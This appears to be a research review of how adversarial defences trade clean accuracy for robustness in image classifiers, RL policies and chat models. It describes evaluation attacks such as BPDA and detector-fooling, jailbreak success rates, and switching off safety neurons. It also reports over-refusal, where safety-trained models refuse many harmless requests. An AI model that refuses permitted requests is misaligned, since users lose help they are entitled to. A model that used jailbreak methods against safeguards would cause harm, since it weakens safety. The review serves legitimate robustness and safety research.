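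The effect of MeanSparse depends on the value of α. On a RaWideResNet-70-16, a variant of the wide residual network, increasing α from 0 (no MeanSparse) to 0.25 raised accuracy under AutoPGD from 73.87% to 74.74% and lowered clean accuracy only from 93.27% to 93.24%. At α = 0.5, both accuracies were lower than without MeanSparse.

The next table compares AutoAttack with the stronger attack that RobustBench lists for two CIFAR-10 networks.

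| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after | AutoAttack, before → after | Stronger attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% → 93.24% | 71.07% → 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under the stronger attack, the two networks are 0.6 and 2.1 points less robust than their originals. MeanSparse therefore seems to have slightly harmed them while making them harder to test. Bunzel uses the 75.28% figure and so ranks the first network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

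Amini and colleagues also report gains of 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Those gains need the same stronger test before anyone relies on them.

### Why the designers' own test missed the problem

When MeanSparse replaces a signal with the mean, it blocks small changes to that signal from affecting the output, so the signal's gradient is zero. The stronger attack avoids this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forward but calculates the gradient as if the blocking step were a smooth function. The attack can then find changes that push many signals out of the blocked range together.

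Amini and colleagues acknowledged that MeanSparse masks gradients, and ran two checks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The first used Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. With MeanSparse at α = 0.2, accuracy under this attack rose from 57.4% to 60.3%. However, Square Attack is much weaker than AutoPGD, which had cut the original network's accuracy to 49.1%, so this check can't show whether MeanSparse protects the images that only a good gradient-based attack can break.

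Their second check was an adaptive version of PGD. It penalised changes to signals that MeanSparse would block, which steered the attack towards signals that would get through.

| α | Clean accuracy | Ordinary 50-step PGD | Adaptive PGD, lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no MeanSparse) | 84.59% | 51.56% | 51.56% |
| 0.20 | 84.32% | 53.89% | 53.56% |
| 0.35 | 83.51% | 55.50% | 55.26% |

The adaptive attack reduced the apparent gain by only a few tenths of a point, so most of it remained. But the attack avoids the blocked signals instead of supplying the missing gradients, so it tests a different weakness from the one BPDA exploits. The ResNet-18 might still have gained some real robustness, but the results for the two larger networks make that doubtful.

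MeanSparse gives little protection to a normally trained network. With α = 0.35, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoPGD from 49.1% to 56.4% at 1/255, but accuracy at 8/255 was only 0.01%. Amini and colleagues conclude that the method needs adversarial training first. Its clean accuracy is therefore "almost unchanged" only in comparison with an adversarially trained network, and it does not recover the accuracy lost in that training.

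### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, kept an accurate network and a robust network separate and averaged their answers. If g(x) and h(x) are the class probabilities from the accurate and robust networks, the mixture is:

(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

The weight α must be at least ½, because an attacker can make the accurate network give almost any answer. The invented numbers below show how a mixture with α = 0.8 could correctly classify a picture of a cat before and after an attack.

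| Picture | Accurate network | Robust network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | cat 0.99, dog 0.01 | cat 0.40, dog 0.45 | cat 0.52, dog 0.36 |
| Attacked | cat 0.00, dog 1.00 | cat 0.70, dog 0.10 | cat 0.56, dog 0.28 |

The robust network misclassifies the unaltered picture by a small margin, so the accurate network's output can correct the error. When the picture is attacked, the robust network classifies it correctly, by a margin large enough to outweigh the accurate network's output.

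At worst, the accurate network puts all its probability on one wrong class, which reduces the correct class's lead by 1 − α. If the correct class leads by m in the robust network, that network contributes αm to the lead. The mixture is therefore guaranteed to keep the right answer whenever m is greater than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 in this example.

In practice, robust networks tend to have larger leads when they are right under attack than when they are wrong on clean images. For a robust ResNet-18, the lead averaged 0.774 on images it still classified correctly under AutoAttack and 0.434 on clean images it got wrong. The accurate network can therefore correct many of the robust network's mistakes on clean images without overturning many of its correct answers under attack.

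Mixing worked well even with a fixed α and ordinary networks. Bai and colleagues combined two WideResNet-34-10s, one trained normally and the other with TRADES. At one setting, the mixture had about 92.5% clean accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the TRADES network alone. Its robust accuracy was about 50% under 20-step PGD.

### Choosing the weight for each picture

Adaptive smoothing uses a third network to set α for each picture. Ideally, this mixing network gives more weight to the accurate network on clean pictures and to the robust network on most attacked ones. Bai and colleagues adapted it from a detector of adversarial examples and trained it with the other two networks frozen.

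Detectors are risky to rely on because an attacker can target them too. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined had a reported detection rate of 71.4% for attacks at 8/255. They made attacked pictures produce nearly the same class scores as a clean picture of another class, even under the random noise the detector used. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detection rate fell to 0%.

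Bai and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the mixing network on attacks also designed to lower α. On CIFAR-100, a mixing network trained on PGD attacks that didn't target it had 40.0% robust accuracy against the same kind of attack but only 23.5% under AutoAttack. Training on both kinds of AutoPGD raised AutoAttack accuracy to 32.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 80.9%. An extra attack aimed at lowering α then reduced robust accuracy only to 32.8%.

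The robust network alone had 37.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so mixing still lost about four points of robustness. There could also be attacks that the mixing network hasn't learned to handle. The guarantee for a fixed α would limit the damage from such attacks only if the designers set a minimum for α.

### MixedNUTS

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, removed the mixing network and returned to a fixed α. They also changed how much each network's certainty counts. The accurate network's favourite class gets a probability of 1 and every other class gets 0, so an attack can't gain anything by making that network more certain. The robust network's class scores go through a formula that makes large leads larger and small leads smaller:

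s · |v|ᵖ · sign(v)

Here v is a class score after rescaling and a step that pushes low scores towards zero. For CIFAR-10, the best settings were s = 5, p = 4 and α = 0.999. A v of 1.5 becomes about 25, while a v of 0.2 becomes 0.008. If 0.2 is the highest of the ten values and the others are close to zero, the robust network's lead in probability is about 0.0008. That is just below the 0.001 needed to override the accurate network, so the accurate network determines the prediction.

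The researchers find these settings by searching a grid of 512 combinations, without training either network. The next table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for each network alone and for the mixture. The attacks use each dataset's standard budget.

| Dataset and method | Accurate network | Robust network | Mixture | Clean points below accurate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing | 98.50% / 0% | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.23% / 68.06% | 3.3 |
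| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 85.21% / 38.72% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 4.7 |

MixedNUTS closes a third to a half of the gap in clean accuracy between the two networks and loses only about one point of robustness. This is a much better trade than halving the training budget, which loses roughly one point of robustness for each point of clean accuracy gained.

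The evidence for robustness is also better for MixedNUTS than for MeanSparse. Giving the accurate network's top class a probability of 1 blocks that network's gradients, so Bai and colleagues built a smooth copy of the system and used it to guide the attacks. They found signs of gradient masking on CIFAR-100 when the attacks received gradients from the copy only through the score formula. Robust accuracy then appeared to be 42.97%, and the gradient-free attack succeeded on 12 images that the gradient-based attacks had missed. With the full copy, robust accuracy was 41.80% and the gradient-free attack succeeded on no further images.

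The result also roughly fits the theory. For CIFAR-10, the researchers chose settings meant to preserve at least 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack, and the mixture's robust accuracy is 98.1% of that network's.

### Which baseline is fair for a mixture?

The accurate network is the fair baseline because anyone who has the mixture already has that network and could use it alone. On CIFAR-10, it needs about a fifth of the computation MixedNUTS does per image. Some of its 98.5% accuracy comes from training on a very large outside image collection, but the mixture benefits from the same images.

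Other baselines make the loss look much smaller. Adaptive smoothing is 0.45 points more accurate on clean images than the normally trained network on the leaderboard. In VanillaBench, the smallest loss for a matched architecture on this track is 0.11 points, which equals the difference between adaptive smoothing's 95.23% and the 95.34% that Bunzel substitutes for a WideResNet-70-16. A reader could easily conclude from either comparison that robustness no longer reduces clean accuracy, but the system contains a network that is 3.3 points more accurate than the system as a whole.

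Bunzel also attributes the 95.23% to MixedNUTS, but RobustBench lists 95.23% for adaptive smoothing and 95.19% for MixedNUTS. The 0.04-point difference in clean accuracy is trivial, but MixedNUTS is 1.65 points more robust.

### Checks for a claim of "no loss"

A claim that a robust network loses no clean accuracy should pass all of these checks:

1. **The baseline is a normally trained network with the same architecture and data.** If the system contains a normal network, that network is the baseline.
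2. **The same system, with the same settings, produces both accuracies.** The robust accuracy is for the full standard budget.
3. **The attack targets the finished system.** The attacker averages over any randomness and supplies substitute gradients wherever the defence blocks them. If the defence is an addition to an existing network, the attacker also tries adversarial examples made on the original. Such borrowed examples aren't enough on their own, because Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best usually succeed less than half the time.
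4. **More effort barely changes the result.** The attack should run until extra steps stop helping, and then start again from other points. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack can often lower accuracy by 10% or more.
5. **There are no signs of masking.** AutoAttack warns that its result may be unreliable if the gradient-free attack lowers accuracy by another 0.2 points after the gradient-based ones. Accuracy should also fall to zero once the budget is very large. If it doesn't, the attack is probably failing.
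6. **Any reported gain in robustness survives the same quality of attack on both networks.** MeanSparse failed this check on CIFAR-10.

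## Do the results carry over to reinforcement learning and language models?

The results carry over only in part. In simulated robot control, pruning an adversarially trained controller often raises its reward under attack without lowering its ordinary reward, but the baseline is again a dense adversarially trained network. In language models, pruning without regard to safety helped slightly in one study and did harm in others. Adversarial training barely changes language models' scores on knowledge tests, but it makes them refuse many more harmless requests.

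### What the reinforcement-learning theorem certifies

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses actions, such as how to move a simulated robot's joints, and training increases the total reward it earns. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, the attacker changes what the policy observes by at most ε, while the simulation continues from the true state. The robustness gap is the policy's expected reward without an attack minus its expected reward under the worst possible attack. The theorem limits this gap from any starting state:

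robustness gap ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

Here α depends on the largest possible reward and the discount on later rewards, and c depends on how random the actions are. L̃ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. As with sparse image classifiers, it is the product of the layers' weight norms, such as their Euclidean norms. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these norms, so pruning can't raise the bound.

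The proof assumes bounded rewards, a feedforward network, and actions that follow either a normal distribution with fixed spread or a softmax over a fixed list of choices. It covers only the removal of individual weights while the others stay the same.

### Why the policy can still get worse

As with image classifiers, lowering an upper limit on sensitivity doesn't necessarily lower the sensitivity itself. Suppose two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, both equal the observation, and the policy's output is h₁ − 0.9h₂. The two terms nearly cancel, so the output changes by only 0.1 when the observation changes by 1. Pruning the smaller weight leaves only h₁, and the output now changes by 1. The upper limit L̃ has fallen by 26%, but the policy is ten times as sensitive. The paper also derives a tighter bound from the network's slope near each state, which pruning can raise.

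The certified bound is also too loose to be informative here. With the paper's settings for one task, Hopper, it equals about 5,900 L̃ times the largest reward per step. Total discounted rewards cannot differ by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is useful only if L̃ is below about 0.034. A policy with such a small L̃ would barely react to its observations.

A small gap also doesn't guarantee a high reward. Pruning every weight would close the gap, because the policy would ignore its observations, but the robot would be useless. Another theorem in the paper accounts for this by adding a term for the reward lost through pruning itself.

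### Rewards with and without an attack

The researchers trained policies for three simulated robots with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, plus a penalty for acting differently when the observation changes slightly. They raised the sparsity gradually after the first quarter of training. The table shows the results of removing the smallest weights, averaged over five runs and scaled so that the reward of the dense adversarially trained policy is 1.00.

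| Task | Best sparsity | Reward without attack | Average reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |

None of these policies lost ordinary reward. With the other pruning rules, the change ranged from a 10% loss to a 29% gain.

These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose each sparsity after seeing the rewards. The paper is also inconsistent about the best sparsity for Walker2d. According to the text, robustness collapses beyond 50%, but the best level in the table is 70%. Individual runs also varied widely, and at 30% sparsity the worst Walker2d run earned only about half the dense policy's reward under attack.

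The paper doesn't report how much ordinary reward the dense policy had lost to adversarial training, so these three results have no standard baseline. But on Hopper, adversarial training barely changed the ordinary reward of pruned policies. If the same is true of dense policies, there is little lost performance to recover on Hopper, unlike on CIFAR-10.

### Pruning language models without targeting safety

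Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around that training. The share of jailbreaks that a model refuses corresponds to robust accuracy, and its performance on ordinary tasks corresponds to clean accuracy. Over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses, also matters because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request.

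Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) reported in *Pruning for Protection* that mild pruning helps. They used Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal it receives, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. They pruned only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, and did no fine-tuning.

Pruning raised Llama 2 Chat's refusal rate on 2,250 jailbreak prompts by an average of 8.5% at 20% sparsity, but at 30% the rate fell below the original model's. The pruned attention layers hold about a third of this model's weights, so the best result came from removing only about 6% of the total. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all.

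The pruned Llama did only slightly worse on ordinary tasks. At 20% sparsity, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 48.3% to 47.5%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 19.7% to 18.2%. But Hasan and colleagues didn't test in their main experiments whether the pruned model also refused more harmless requests, so some of the extra refusals could reflect a general tendency to refuse.

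Their evidence against automated attacks is very weak. On ten harmful requests, the attack succeeded four times against the original model, never at 30% sparsity, and four times at 40%. The benefit appeared at only one of the four sparsity levels they tested, so it may well be chance, although they call it statistically significant.

Heavier or cruder pruning has made models less safe. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed 12.5% to 25% of the layers from four small chat models. The share of plainly unsafe requests that the models refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%, and their mathematics scores fell to at most 7% of their original values.

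Fine-tuning repaired only part of this damage. In the main comparison, training on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) brought mathematics scores back to 10% to 55% of the original, depending on the model and the training set-up. The effect on refusals depended on the training data. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Fine-tuning with safety examples restored its refusals of both unsafe and harmless requests. After fine-tuning on a mixture without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

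*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) also found that pruning made models less safe, in this case models that process both images and text, pruned to 50% sparsity. Restoring a small number of neurons important for safety recovered more than 35% of the loss in three models but only about 14% in two others. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey, suggests that pruning makes a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts more similar.

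These findings don't directly contradict the result for Llama 2, because removing whole layers or half the weights is much more drastic than removing 6%. The pattern is similar in normally trained image classifiers, where mild pruning helped slightly and heavy pruning did harm.

### Removing weights linked to harmful answers

Pruning reduces harmful answers much more when it targets the weights most active in producing them. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly each weight contributed to unsafe and safe answers, then removed about 3% of the weights in small steps. The table shows each measure before and after pruning, with quality scored out of 10.

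| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

Mistral-7B wrongly refuses twice as many harmless requests as before, although Si and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as minimal. Even at this sparsity, it matters a great deal which weights are removed. When they removed 3% of the weights uniformly in a single pass, answer quality fell to 2.70.

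*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives more reason to measure over-refusal. When the researchers pruned weights linked to harmful answers, models with safety training refused more often, and larger reductions in harm tended to come with larger increases in refusal. In some models, including Llama, most of the reduction in harm remained after the researchers disabled refusal, so increased refusal doesn't explain all of it.

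### Pruning temporarily during fine-tuning

The closest counterpart to the combined method comes from Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*. They wanted to stop a model's safety from depending on a small group of neurons, because anyone who can download a model can switch those neurons off. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the neurons on which refusals depend most, and freeze their weights.
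2. Switch these neurons off in stages, most important first, while fine-tuning the rest of the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The other neurons have to learn to refuse without them.
3. Switch all the original neurons back on.

The finished model is therefore dense. The next table shows results before and after, with jailbreak success averaged over ten kinds of prompt.

| Model | Jailbreak success | Over-refusal | Change in MMLU score |
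|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% | −1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% | +0.7 |

This is a large gain in robustness for a small loss of ability, measured against the original models rather than other robust ones. The over-refusal figures are less convincing because each comes from only 100 harmless requests, and the fine-tuning data included 150 others from the same test set.

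Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also ran the control that is missing from the image studies, giving Gemma the same fine-tuning without any pruning. They then attacked the models by switching off neurons. On a scale where 0 means no harmful help, the original model scored 0.71, the model with fine-tuning alone 0.52, and the model with the full method 0.23. Switching off random neurons during fine-tuning gave 0.50, so the choice of neurons accounts for most of the benefit. But they ran the control only against the type of attack that the method was designed to resist, so it doesn't show how much pruning contributed to the improvement against jailbreak prompts.

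The method also leaves out adversarial training, since its fine-tuning data contains no jailbreaks. It may share more with dropout than with permanent pruning.

### Adversarial training inside the model

An attacker can't change a word by 3%, so the formula for adversarial training on images doesn't apply directly to text. Researchers instead alter the numbers that represent the text inside the model, either at the input (embeddings) or in a later layer (activations). Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, write the altered activations as:

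h′ = h + λ · v / ‖v‖

The inner step finds a direction v that pushes the model towards a harmful answer, and λ sets the size of the push. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite the push. An additional loss usually keeps the trained model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects ordinary performance. Their own method, DAT, alters embeddings and also trains on a much wider variety of prompts, written by a second language model. In the table, an attack counts as successful if any of five methods works.

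| Model and training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Altered embeddings | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Altered activations | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| DAT | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Altered embeddings | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| DAT | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

The models keep almost all their knowledge, but the share of harmless requests they answer falls by about 20 to 28 percentage points. Someone who looked only at MMLU scores would conclude that making the models robust had barely reduced their performance.

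With milder training, the model refuses fewer harmless requests but is also less robust. When Hu and colleagues tuned DAT to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the original Llama, it was only about as robust as earlier methods, and their strongest attack succeeds against those methods at least 77% of the time.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports a larger loss of ability. Llama 2 scored only 0.13 on utility after training with altered activations, and the paper calls the loss from altered embeddings significant. The papers use different models and measures, so they don't show which estimate is more typical.

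### Which image results have a counterpart?

More varied training data helps both image classifiers and language models. Generated images improved robust classifiers, and increasing the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama from 54% to 22%. Llama still answered about the same share of harmless requests.

Weak tests also make models in both fields look more robust than they are. Four of the five attacks on the Llama model trained with altered embeddings succeeded at most 13% of the time, but the fifth succeeded 88% of the time.

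Language models have no agreed perturbation budget. A perturbation of a given size inside a model doesn't correspond to any particular change in wording, and a jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt. Hu and colleagues set the budget to infinity during training and limited only the number of attack steps. Language models therefore have no equivalent of the 4/255 budget for "moderate" adversarial training, but researchers can still vary the number of attack steps or the weight on harmless requests.

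There is no equivalent of AutoAttack either. Hu and colleagues count a request as broken if any of their five attacks succeeds, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko average over ten kinds of prompt, and the latent-training study by Chen and colleagues uses seven attacks and an average harmfulness score. Measures of ordinary behaviour also differ. On harmless requests from the same test set, Hu and colleagues report that the original Llama 3 8B fails to comply 34% of the time, while Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report that it wrongly refuses only 5% of the time.
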